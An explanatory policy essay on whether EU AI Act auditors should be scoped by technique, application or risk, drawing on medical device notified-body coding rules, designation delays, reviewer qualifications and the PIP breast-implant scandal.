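# Should AI auditor competence be scoped by technique, application domain or risk?

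## What an auditor's scope decides

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system or model by an outside organisation, the auditor. Regulators, customers and developers want outside assessments because whoever built the system has a stake in the result. But an auditor that can test software for reading X-rays may not know how to test credit-scoring software. Authorities that approve auditors therefore tend to approve them for only some systems. An auditor's scope is the written limit on what it may assess.

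An AI auditor's scope can be defined by technique (how the system works), application (what the system is for) or risk (what harm it could do). The choice matters because it can determine whether a particular system falls within the auditor's scope.

### Who sets the limit, and on whom

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has a formal procedure for setting an auditor's scope. Before selling certain AI systems, a provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess such systems. An organisation that wants this role applies to its country's notifying authority and states which types of AI system it wants to assess. If the authority finds the applicant competent, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states.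 The notification must list the assessment activities, the types of AI system and the proof of competence, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), a reprint of the Act's rule.

Since July 2026, applicants and authorities have had to describe those types using a common list of codes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to add this list. Each code covers one type of product or technology, and the Commission can add, move or withdraw codes as the technology changes. The notifying authority decides what scope to grant, but it can only use codes on the list, so an auditor's scope cannot show a skill that has no code.

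These requirements apply to the organisation. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to have "the requisite competence in the specific field" and permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI system, but the body's scope doesn't name individuals. A body might hold a code because four of its three hundred employees qualified it for that code, and it would still hold the code if it assigned an audit to a fifth employee who had never tested a model.

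An auditor can deal with that problem by recording what each of its reviewers may examine and assigning work accordingly. European medical device law uses codes for both the auditing organisation and its individual reviewers. Limits on individuals can also be too strict. A rule that every reviewer must be competent for the whole system would exclude nearly everyone, because hardly anyone understands radiology, statistics and computer security well enough to review a complicated medical system alone. An organisation can instead have specialists in the three fields review the system together.

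### Three kinds of scope and two kinds of error

A technique-based scope covers a way of building systems or a type of data, such as machine learning on images. An application-based scope covers a product or use, such as medical devices or lifts. A risk-based scope can cover a kind of harm, so an auditor may look for discrimination in any system but not sign off its physical safety. It can also set the depth of assessment, so one auditor may review documents while another may run its own tests on the most dangerous systems.

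Scoping auditors by risk is easy to confuse with classifying AI systems by risk. The AI Act is a risk-based law in that its risk categories determine which systems need checking, but they don't determine who is fit to check them. For auditors, the Act mostly uses something like product categories, along with a set of technology codes.

People who favour different kinds of scope make different assumptions about which knowledge carries over. Those who favour application codes assume that a reviewer who knows how hospitals go wrong can learn a new type of model. Those who favour technique codes assume that a reviewer who knows the model can learn how hospitals go wrong. Anyone who prefers scopes by harm assumes that the methods for finding, say, discrimination work about equally well in a hospital and a bank.

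Any scope can admit an auditor who cannot do the job or exclude one who can. The first error harms the people who rely on the certificate, and it may stay hidden for years because a weak audit looks like a strong one until something fails. The second harms companies waiting for an assessment and people waiting for the product, and it quickly shows up as a queue. An authority that fears scandal will favour narrow scopes, while one that hears mostly from impatient manufacturers will favour broad ones. According to Springlex's *Article 37 Challenge to the competence of notified bodies* (2024), the AI Act requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, cases in which there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. This remedy for the first error helps only after somebody has noticed a reason for doubt.

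Narrower codes reduce the number of incompetent auditors, in exchange for longer queues, only if the codes track competence. A list that sorted auditors by the programming language of the software would both turn away good auditors and let in bad ones, however fine its divisions. The dispute between technique, application and risk is largely about which of them tracks competence best.

### Four activities that people call auditing

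Auditors' scopes also differ because their work differs. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. The AI Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces, covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in the categories the Act regulates more strictly. A notified body may carry out the assessment, but in many cases the provider does it alone.

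In accreditation, an accreditation body examines an auditing organisation and confirms that it is competent for stated activities. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, calls this "an essential means of verifying the competence" of assessment bodies, in text reprinted by Prighter. Designation is the separate official decision that gives a notified body its legal power, and an authority can use an accreditation certificate as evidence when making it.

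In management-system certification, the auditor checks whether a company has procedures for tasks such as testing releases and recording incidents, and whether staff follow them. The best-known basis for this certification in AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A certified company can still sell a system that ranks patients badly, because certification doesn't require anyone to test the rankings.

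A model evaluator tests what a model or agent can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The evaluator usually produces a report of findings, with no legal pass mark. Skill at one of these four activities is weak evidence of skill at another, and a scope of just "AI" would hide the difference.

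### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the listed EU product laws and needs outside assessment under that law. The second, with exceptions for minor tasks, is when the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

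Of those eight areas, only biometrics can involve a notified body. It covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (official technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply) may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to the notified body, unless it can rely on substitute specifications from the Commission. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline since updated. If the rest come late, biometric providers may have to use a notified body. Where police, immigration or asylum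 authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Providers of systems in the other seven areas assess themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, in which providers check their own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. Software that recommends who gets unemployment benefit, or scores mortgage applicants, can therefore reach the market without outside review, and scope codes don't affect it. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. Scopes narrow enough to cause a shortage of auditors would therefore weaken the case for auditing more systems.

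AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. For medical devices, a notified body usually carries it out. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing's rule of thumb that AI devices count as high-risk from roughly class IIa upwards, where class I is the lowest. Some other product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

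The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the base for many systems, and the models themselves do not go through a notified body. But if the company that made a model also builds a system on it, such as one for emotion recognition, and that system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must entrust the work to notified bodies.

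Little of this applies yet. The requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed both, citing delays in standards and in the appointment of national authorities.

### A triage system and its possible auditors

A hospital might use triage software that a company built on another developer's general-purpose model. The software reads referral letters and scans, ranks patients by urgency, and books further tests without anyone confirming each booking.

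Whether the triage software needs an outside assessor depends on what its provider intends it to do. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without any clinical assessment or diagnosis. That use is high-risk, but the provider assesses it alone. A tool that only schedules medical appointments falls outside that category. The triage software here interprets scans to judge how ill a particular person is, which very probably makes it a medical device of class IIa or above, so a notified body would assess it. The 2026 amendment confirms that the device procedure applies even where a system is also on the Annex III list.

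Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft interpretation, one module with a listed high-risk use can make an entire combined system high-risk, so the booking function can become high-risk too. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the draft extends the principle to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Eglovitch also describes a December 2025 proposal to make device law the main rulebook for medical AI. That would change which statute the auditor cites more than what the auditor has to understand.

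An auditor of hospital triage software needs several kinds of knowledge. Suppose a family doctor's letter describes a headache in mild terms, the scan shows a small bleed, and the software puts the patient in the middle of the queue. To tell a rare slip from a pattern, the auditor must know how urgent a small bleed is, how often referring doctors understate symptoms, and whether this hospital's scanner produces images like those in the provider's tests. The fault may also lie in the underlying model. Its developer might release an update that shifts the rankings even though the triage company has changed nothing, or a stray phrase in a letter ("seen last week, routine") might outweigh the scan. Only someone who knows how such models respond to wording, and who thinks to rerun the tests after an update, is likely to catch these faults. The auditor must also check the bookings. The software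 might order a scan with contrast dye for a patient whose kidney disease appears on page four of the letter, or get an error message and book the same test three times. The auditor has to follow the whole sequence of actions, check what the software has permission to do, and find out whether staff can reverse a mistake in time.

Under an application-based scope, the auditor would be a specialist in medical devices, preferably one that knows diagnostic software. A body with fifteen years of experience in imaging products and none with language models would qualify. It would ask good questions about the bleed but could easily miss the update.

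A technique-based scope requires the auditor to know image and text processing, generative models and agents. A laboratory that tests language models every day but has never worked with a hospital would qualify. It would soon find that wording changes the ranking, but it would struggle to tell which of the changed rankings endanger a patient.

The effect of a risk-based scope depends on what risk means. If scope is set by kind of harm, one auditor may examine delayed treatment and another unequal treatment of patient groups, and the second might be a firm that has so far examined only hiring software. If scope is set by the depth of audit required, a system that can delay urgent care without anyone noticing belongs in the most demanding tier, where the auditor must be able to test the software thoroughly itself and not just read its documentation. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't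 ensure that the auditor knows anything about hospitals or language models.

One could require a single organisation to have all of this expertise, but each added requirement reduces the number of bodies that qualify. Alternatively, the device specialist could hire outside experts for what it lacks. The AI Act allows this if the notified body has enough competence of its own to evaluate the outsiders' work. To evaluate a language-model tester's work, the device specialist would therefore still need some knowledge of language-model testing.

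## How medical device codes decide who may review what

Medical device authorities had this staffing problem long before AI. A drug-coated stent needs one reviewer who knows arteries, another who knows medicines, and an auditor who can tell whether the factory keeps its products sterile. The EU handles this with a list of codes in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017). The codes set a notified body's scope and guide whom it assigns to each assessment.

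### Four families of codes

The regulation has one list of codes for medical devices and another for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. The device list has 71 codes, of which 44 reflect a device's design and intended purpose. Of those 44, the 26 beginning with MDA cover active devices (roughly, those that need a power source, plus software), and the 18 beginning with MDN cover the rest, from hip implants to bandages. Another 14 codes, beginning with MDS, mark special characteristics, such as being sterile or containing a medicine. The last 13, beginning with MDT, mark technologies and processes, such as metalworking or production in clean rooms.

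In recital 2 the Commission calls for a "multi-dimensional typology", so that notified bodies are fully competent for the devices they assess. That would be hard to achieve with a single dimension. If codes covered only purpose, a steel bone screw and an absorbable screw that releases an antibiotic would share a code, although the second needs a reviewer who knows pharmacology. If codes covered only technology, the steel screw would share one with a steel wheelchair. Separate dimensions also keep the list to 71 codes. A code for every combination of one of the 44 purposes with any set of the 14 characteristics would mean about 720,000 codes, even before counting manufacturing processes.

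The rules for applying the codes come from the *Explanatory note on MDR codes* (2019) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of all member states. MDR stands for Medical Device Regulation. The note isn't legally binding, and it had not been revised as of December 2026, when OpenRegulatory's *MDCG guidance, in plain English* still listed the 2019 version as current.

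The two roles that matter most here are the product reviewer, who examines a device's technical documentation, and the site auditor, who visits the manufacturer and checks its quality management system.

| Family | Number of codes | What the codes describe | Codes per device | Whom they mainly select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA and MDN | 44 | Design and intended purpose | Exactly one | Product reviewers |
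| MDS | 14 | Special characteristics | None to several | Product reviewers |
| MDT | 13 | Technologies and processes | One to several | Site auditors |

### How a device gets its codes

A manufacturer applying for a certificate states what type of device it makes and which technologies it uses. The notified body checks the manufacturer's codes or assigns its own, and makes the final decision on them. It then uses the codes to check whether its designation allows it to take the job and whether it has suitable staff available. It picks the review team after both sides have signed a contract.

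Each device gets exactly one MDA or MDN code. If several fit, the notified body uses the one listed first, because the drafters put the codes that require very specific technological knowledge at the top. For example, a surgical laser for correcting eyesight fits both MDA 0302, for devices that use non-ionising radiation, and MDA 0309, for ophthalmological devices, so it gets MDA 0302. Under that code, the reviewer is someone who knows lasers, and someone else on the team, such as a clinical specialist, has to provide the knowledge of eyes.

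Device law scopes auditors only partly by application. Some of the codes for "design and intended purpose" name a medical field, and others name a physical principle. When both kinds could apply to a therapeutic device, such as a laser, the order of the list usually favours the physical principle.

Following list order doesn't always lead to the right person, so MDCG lets a notified body make an exception if it writes down a short reason. Its example is a heater-cooler unit, which changes the temperature of a patient's blood during heart surgery. List order would put the unit under MDA 0303, for devices that heat or cool. The notified body instead chooses MDA 0306, for devices that circulate blood outside the body, because staff with that experience are better suited to assessing the unit's risks.

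The horizontal codes, MDS and MDT, come afterwards. A device gets every MDS code that applies, but only the MDT codes for its main production steps. Making an electronic thermometer from raw materials involves processing metal, plastic and chemicals, but the thermometer gets only two MDT codes, one for electronic components and one for packaging and labelling. The main steps can include a supplier's work. A company that buys its implants ready-made still needs the codes for how the supplier makes them, because the auditor may have to visit the supplier.

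Some codes are too broad for a body whose staff know only part of the field. The authority can then attach a condition to the body's designation, and the body can attach one to an individual's authorisation. MDCG rejects "excluding class III devices" as a condition on the code for orthopaedic implants because it refers only to the highest risk class and doesn't identify a gap in the staff's knowledge. MDCG would accept a condition that includes only orthopaedic plates and screws and excludes spinal implants. This is an argument against using risk class alone to measure competence, because an artificial hip and an artificial heart valve are both in class III but need different reviewers.

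### Coding a bone graft

A sterile bone graft substitute made from animal bone, for example, has no power source, so it needs an MDN code. MDCG lists such grafts under MDN 1102, for bone and orthopaedic implants. The graft also gets two codes for special characteristics, MDS 1003 because it contains animal tissue and MDS 1005 because it is sterile. If the patient's body absorbs the graft, it also gets MDS 1008.

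To produce the graft, the manufacturer treats the bone with chemicals, heats it, grinds and sieves it, and finishes the work in a clean room. The MDT codes are 2009 for processing animal material, 2008 for clean rooms and 2011 for packaging. MDCG doesn't add the codes for chemical and mineral processing because it treats those steps as part of processing animal material.

The notified body can now look up who holds these codes. To review the documentation, it needs product reviewers who together hold MDN 1102 and the MDS codes. These might be an engineer who has worked on bone implants, a biologist who can judge whether the process removes infectious agents, and a microbiologist who checks the sterilisation data, though one person may hold several of the codes. To audit the factory, it needs site auditors who cover the three MDT codes.

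*Guidance on the Information Required for Conformity assessment bodies' Personnel* (2017), by the Notified Body Operations Group, describes other members of the team. A clinician integrated into the assessment body's work decides whether an outside specialist, here probably an orthopaedic surgeon, should review the clinical evidence. One or more final reviewers check that the team has followed the procedures. The final reviewers must together hold every code in the project, but they need broader and less specific knowledge than the product reviewers.

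### Coding the triage software

MDCG assigns all stand-alone software, meaning software that isn't part of a physical device, to MDA 0315, "Software", reasoning that assessing software takes very specific knowledge. The hospital triage software therefore falls under MDA 0315, even though it is a diagnostic tool and could fit MDA 0204, which covers other devices that monitor or diagnose and is higher in the list.

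MDCG's only example of a product under MDA 0315 is a radiotherapy planning system. The triage software gets the same code, as would a stand-alone app that calculates insulin doses with a fixed formula. The triage company could replace its language model with hand-written rules and keep its codes, because no code distinguishes a decision tree from a neural network, image analysis from text processing, or a model that ranks patients from an agent that books their tests.

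Among the horizontal codes, MDS 1009 covers devices that incorporate software, use it or are controlled by it. MDCG gives an infusion pump as an example. A cautious body might also assign MDS 1009 to the triage software, but this would add little information, since anyone who holds MDA 0315 should already know how to assess software.

The MDT codes fit worst. MDCG's rules require at least one for every device, but none of the 13 covers writing software, training a model or releasing an update. The nearest matches are probably labelling (MDT 2011) and installation (MDT 2012). NBOG wants notified bodies to authorise site auditors by technology code, so the auditor who examines how the triage company controls model updates could hold all the formally required codes through experience with labelling and installation.

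A careful notified body can fill these gaps. MDCG lets product reviewers join a site visit when the auditors lack knowledge of the product. An authority could also attach a condition to MDA 0315, such as "excluding software that uses machine learning", although MDCG gives no sample conditions for that code. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires bodies to set detailed criteria for staff within each subdivision of their scope and to assemble teams with enough experience of the technology. A body could therefore divide its software reviewers into specialists in images, language models and agents.

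One advantage of the coarse code is that notified bodies can apply it to language models without waiting for an amendment, even though the Commission wrote it in 2017. But a manufacturer or hospital can't use the code to distinguish a body with three experienced language-model testers from a body with none. This weakness matters for the proposal to reuse the software codes for AI.

### Diagnostics codes name the test method

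The Commission's diagnostics list covers techniques in much more detail. It has 80 codes, including 33 for design and intended purpose. Fourteen codes beginning with IVP cover the examination procedures that a reviewer must know, such as microscopy, chromatography, immunoassays and flow cytometry (a method that counts and sorts cells by passing them through a beam of light). Another 12 codes, beginning with IVD, cover laboratory and clinical disciplines, such as virology and genetics.

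The MDCG's *Explanatory note on IVDR codes* (2021) shows how specific the IVP codes can be. (IVDR is the regulation on in vitro diagnostics.) A test that identifies leukaemia cells by flow cytometry gets IVP 3006, so the body has to find someone who knows that method. A test that measures creatinine, a waste product in blood, by a colour change gets one code for biochemistry and another for spectroscopy. General experience with leukaemia or kidney tests wouldn't be enough to review these devices.

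The divisions are uneven, however. IVP 3012, physical chemistry, covers both electrodes that measure salts and mass spectrometers that identify microbes, which are very different instruments. The IVP codes also describe only laboratory methods. Software that detects cancer markers in images of tissue might get the code for microscopy, but no IVP code would require its reviewer to understand image-recognition models.

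The codes for diagnostic software give more information about its application than the codes for device software. Diagnostic software gets a code for its intended use as well as IVS 1009, the code for stand-alone software. The tissue-image software would thus be under both IVR 0301, for cancer diagnosis and monitoring, and IVS 1009. Under the device list, MDA 0315 replaces the medical code, so the triage software's code doesn't show that its reviewer should know about scans or emergencies.

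MDCG is also more flexible about how many purpose codes a diagnostic can have. The normal rule is again one per product, but a stomach test that combines assays for infections, food intolerances and cancer markers may get several, because no single code covers all its risks. The triage software similarly combines functions, but the device note gives no example of a product with several purpose codes.

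### What a reviewer must have done

A notified body that holds a code must still assign each file to someone authorised to review it. Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation requires the body to keep a matrix of what each person may do, and records of the knowledge and experience that support each authorisation.

A product reviewer must have a degree or equivalent qualification in a relevant subject, such as medicine, pharmacy or engineering, and four years' professional experience in healthcare products or related activities. For two of those years, the reviewer must have designed, made, tested or used the device or technology under review, or worked on the scientific aspects to be assessed. The reviewer must also know device law, the relevant standards, risk management and clinical evaluation. A site auditor needs the same level of education and four years of the same kind of experience,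 but two of those years must be in quality management, and the auditor must have training in audit techniques.

The phrase "device or technology" allows experience with either the application or the technique. A doctor who has used triage software for two years could satisfy that part of the rule, and so could an engineer who has tested language models for two years. The doctor also meets the four-year requirement easily, but an engineer who has tested language models only for banks would probably fail it, however good the tests were. A body can authorise someone who doesn't fully meet the criteria only in exceptional circumstances, and it must justify the decision to the authority.

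Software is one of nine areas for which Annex VII requires specific criteria. NBOG suggests a background in computer science or a related field, practical programming experience, and at least two years of assessing medical or other critical software. Reviewers should understand testing, debugging, version control, cybersecurity and data protection. These criteria are sensible for reviewing an infusion pump's software, but they don't mention machine learning, and a programmer who has never trained or tested a model could meet all of them. The European Commission's work list, *MDCG Subgroups / Working Groups, and their guidance and other documents* (2024), marks the NBOG guide for an update.

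People who already work at a notified body can gain the two years of specific experience by reviewing files. According to the MDCG's *Questions and answers* (2025), five full assessments of technical documentation under the relevant code, spread over at least two years, can be enough. If the code covers a broad range of devices, the person must have assessed different devices within it or accept a limited authorisation, so somebody whose five files were all radiotherapy planning systems shouldn't get unrestricted authorisation for MDA 0315. The guideline is easy to check, but it measures exposure better than skill, because a reviewer who missed the same type of fault in all five files would have the same count as one who found it.

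At designation, a notified body needs at least one authorised person for each code and role, and MDCG recommends two. Each extra code can therefore mean recruiting more people, which is partly why the number of codes affects the supply of auditors.

The European Commission's December 2025 plan to reform device law would leave most of this in place. Its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would relax the employment rules for the people who authorise reviewers and make final decisions, but would not change the qualifications required of product reviewers.

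### The earlier directives and the PIP scandal

Scopes for notified bodies are older than the 2017 regulation. Under the device directives of the 1990s, European Commission guidelines on designation came with a model CV for device experts and accreditation rules for a scope called "Sterile Medical Devices". National regulators later endorsed NBOG guidance, dated 2009, on how authorities should define a body's scope, as SRA's *EU notified body operations group makes headway* reported. NBOG then drafted new lists for the 2017 regulations, containing 171 codes according to Citeline's *Over 170 Provisional Draft Codes Published For Notified Body Designation*. The Commission's final lists contain 151.

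A scandal between the 2009 guidance and the new lists did much to shape the reforms. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved documentation. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved PIP's quality system, had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2013, a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

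This was mainly a failure of conduct. PIP deceived its auditor, and an expert in silicone chemistry would have read the same false documentation. Breast implants now share the code MDN 1104 with hernia meshes and contraceptive coils, though an authority can exclude them from a notified body's scope if the body's staff don't know them. Narrower codes wouldn't have helped much, because a body with breast implant specialists could still have announced its visits and left the invoices unread.

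Competence arguably mattered too, because a more skilful auditor might have compared the company's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. But no product or technology code records skill in detecting fraud. How much the auditor was to blame remained in dispute for years. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

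The audit rules contain most of the remedies for problems of conduct. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits. Annex VII now requires these visits, and also requires bodies to compare samples of manufactured devices with the technical documentation and to rotate the members of assessment teams. An AI company could repeat PIP's trick by giving the auditor one model and hospitals another. The comparable check would be to test the version hospitals use.

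At the same time, the Commission tightened the supervision of competence through a separate regulation of September 2013. An organisation that wanted to become a notified body had to state its fields of competence using the existing codes, and representatives of two other member states joined the on-site assessment. In the recitals, the Commission warned that technical progress had increased the risk of notified bodies lacking competence in new technologies that emerged within their existing scope. The same risk exists today with MDA 0315. Unless a condition on its designation prevents it, a body that earned the code by showing it could assess radiotherapy planning software may accept an application for a triage system built on a language model.

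## Designation delays and reviewer shortages under the medical device rules

A notified body can use a code only after its national authority has designated it for that code. Designation under the 2017 regulations has taken about three years, averaging 1,041 days for medical devices and 1,166 days for diagnostics, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). In the early years there were too few notified bodies for the manufacturers that needed certificates, and the EU extended its deadlines several times to keep products on the market.

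The evidence suggests that detailed codes caused only a small part of the original designation delay, so that delay is not a strong reason to avoid them for AI auditors. However, the codes do seem to make it slow for an existing body to add a new field.

### From application to notification

The applicant sends its national authority a list of the codes it wants, with evidence about its staff and procedures. The authority has 30 days to check that the application is complete. It then reviews the content and sends a preliminary report to the Commission.

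The Commission and MDCG appoint a joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. The team studies the documents and visits the applicant with the national authority. Afterwards the applicant receives a list of shortcomings, most of which concern its procedures or resources, and must plan and make corrections. The joint team gives an opinion on the plan, and the authority eventually decides whether to designate the body and for which codes. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have 28 days to object. The designation takes effect the day after it appears in the EU's public database.

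Much of the designation process is spent on corrections. According to the European Commission, the longest step for device bodies was the on-site checking and approval of the corrective plan, with a median of 245 days. The second longest was the wait between the joint team's opinion on the plan and the national authority's decision, with a median of 197 days. For diagnostics, the medians were 194 and 134 days respectively. The Commission points out that the joint team takes no part in either step. The Commission has an interest in saying so, because its own experts sit on the team and the team's findings help determine how much an applicant must correct. But it is hard to blame the team for the second wait, which begins after the team has given its opinion.

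Applications opened on 26 November 2017, two days after the final codes appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Some 20 bodies were due to apply straight away, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Commission Issues A Last-Minute Implementing Regulation For Notified Bodies*. NBOG's guide to the procedure implied a wait of 20 months, as Medtech Insight's *EU Notified Body Designation Process* noted at the time. The first device designation went to the British arm of BSI, a standards and certification company, in January 2019. The process has since become faster than the average suggests. In the Commission's data, the latest device body took 745 days and the latest diagnostics body 686.

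### Bodies, certificates and staff

The Commission pays for regular surveys of all notified bodies. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the latest results, including the number of bodies at each round since 2023.

| Data up to | Bodies designated for devices, diagnostics or both | Bodies designated for diagnostics |
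|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10 |
| December 2023 | 45 | 12 |
| December 2024 | 51 | 13 |
| December 2025 | 53 | 19 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 19 |

All but one of the 53 bodies can assess devices. Of the 51 device bodies that the European Commission counted in October 2025, 45 had already held a designation under the old directives. Authorities had therefore spent most of eight years approving, under stricter rules, organisations that were already doing this work.

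Meanwhile, applications piled up. By the end of 2020, members of Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, had received 1,661 device applications under the new regulation and issued 180 certificates, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). By the end of 2022, the totals were 9,615 and 2,439. By the end of 2025, they were 25,978 and 13,953, so the bodies had begun to catch up.

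The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 32,898 device applications and 18,010 certificates across all bodies by February 2026. The difference isn't the number of devices still waiting, because the applications include 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate and others that manufacturers withdrew or bodies refused, and one application can lead to several certificates.

The arrival of more bodies has not clearly shortened the wait for certificates. Among bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a quality system and a product, 51% said they typically needed 13 to 18 months from the signed contract, and another 41% needed more than 18 months. Two years earlier, the share needing more than 18 months was 37%, according to figures that Casus Consulting (2024), a regulatory consultancy, took from the same series of surveys. These percentages count each body equally,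 regardless of its size.

By 2026 a general staff shortage was an unlikely explanation. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that in December 2025 the bodies had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time people working on assessments, including 1,132 contractors, and another 1,301 in administration and support. Of the total, 854 had relevant clinical expertise. The number of contractors doing assessments had fallen by 11% in six months, and 48 of the 52 device bodies were accepting new clients. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted an expert as saying some bodies were starting to run out of work.

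Some reviewers may have spare capacity because manufacturers have dropped products that would have needed review. RAPS (2026) also reported a finding by the consultancy EY that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the regulations.

New reviewers also take time to qualify. Team-NB (2023) complained that notified bodies needed a lot of capacity for constant training. A recruit who gains the required experience by reviewing files may need two years before the body can authorise them, so a body that hires in response to a queue may not be able to authorise the new reviewer until after the queue has cleared.

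### Codes that few bodies hold

Another notified body that can assess only bandages does not help a pacemaker manufacturer. Medtech Insight's *80% Of MDR Device-Related Codes Are Offered By Over 20 Notified Bodies* reported that 80% of the device codes were each offered by more than 20 bodies, which leaves about 14 of the 71 codes with 20 bodies or fewer. The European Commission found that the codes with low coverage generally concern very complex devices that need specialised expertise, such as active implantable devices, which include pacemakers and implanted drug pumps.

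A rare code doesn't always mean a shortage, because demand may be low too. Few companies make pacemakers, for example. Bodies may also hold a code without certifying anything under it. In the February 2026 survey, 21 device bodies had the reprocessing of single-use devices within their scope, but only one had issued any certificates for it. Counts by code also don't show how much expertise varies among holders of a broad code, such as the one for software.

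Refusals show more directly how often scope is an obstacle for manufacturers. By February 2026, device bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, the most common reason they gave was the limits of their scope, cited 156 times, or 30% of the reasons given. Incomplete applications accounted for 25%, and the bodies cited their own lack of resources only 30 times.

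These figures are shaky. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, a summary of the round from February 2025, gives scope as the reason for 26% of refusals, while the European Commission puts it at 55%. Several bodies have changed how they count refusals. More importantly, a manufacturer that sees its product doesn't fit a body's codes will normally not apply, so it isn't counted among the refusals. The effect of a refusal for scope also varies. It may delay the manufacturer by a few weeks if twenty other bodies hold the right code, or leave it without options if none of the holders has time.

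### How much of the delay the codes caused

The late publication of the codes probably mattered little. NBOG's drafts had been public since August 2017, and *EU Commission Proposes Codes for Medical Devices Under MDR/IVDR*, in In Compliance Magazine, reported that the Commission had issued a draft regulation in late September. An applicant could do most of the preparation from these drafts. None of the tools for formal designation was ready either while bodies were preparing their applications, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Apply For EU MDR/IVDR Designations Despite Document Shortfall*. Late codes might explain a few weeks of delay in the winter of 2017, but they can't explain why a body that applied years later, with the final list in hand, still waited more than two years.

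The length of the list is a more plausible cause. An applicant must show that it has an authorised person for each code and role, and many of the shortcomings that assessors find concern the resource requirements. But bodies received 92% of the device codes they applied for and 97% of the diagnostics codes, so authorities seldom rejected a code outright, although bodies may have left out the codes they expected to fail. Even without codes, an authority would still have to check that somebody at the body understood pacemakers. The codes add the work of proving this separately for each entry on the list. The Commission's figures don't show how many days that work took, because they divide the process by stage and not by the reason for each delay.

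Comparing diagnostics with devices can't show that a longer code list delays designation. Diagnostics has 80 codes against 71 for devices, and its average designation took 125 days longer. But the two slowest steps were shorter for diagnostics, and so was the latest designation. The diagnostics rules had also changed more, because they involved a notified body in assessing many tests that had not needed one before.

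The drop in designation times is better evidence. The latest device body took about 300 days less than the average to be designated, and the list of codes was the same, so the difference must have another cause. Most likely, authorities and applicants had learned the procedure, and authorities had fewer applications to handle at once.

Bodies competed heavily for assessors' attention at first because the regulations required every existing body to apply again. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* counted 50 bodies that still held the old device designation and 19 that held the old diagnostics one. Their applications went to national authorities and joint teams that were using the new procedure for the first time. Then the pandemic disrupted on-site audits. A shorter list of codes would not have solved any of these problems. It might have helped more to let existing bodies keep working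 under their old scope while authorities reassessed them in stages, although the PIP scandal had given the EU good reason not to assume they were competent.

Manufacturers also waited because their own files took a long time to assess. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 device bodies said half or fewer of the submissions they received were complete. Stricter rules on clinical evidence made this worse. In a survey for the European Commission, 71% of bodies said more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. According to the survey summary from February 2025, manufacturers accounted for 58% of certification time and notified bodies for 42%.

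The notified bodies supplied all of these figures, and they would rather blame the files than themselves. Many manufacturers blame vague guidance and notified bodies that interpret the same rule differently. Both sides can be right about the same file. If a reviewer asks for more clinical data, the manufacturer may have submitted too little, the guidance may have been unclear, or the reviewer may not know the product well enough to see that the existing data suffice. Only the last would be a failure of competence that better codes might prevent, but the surveys record all three as time spent on an incomplete file.

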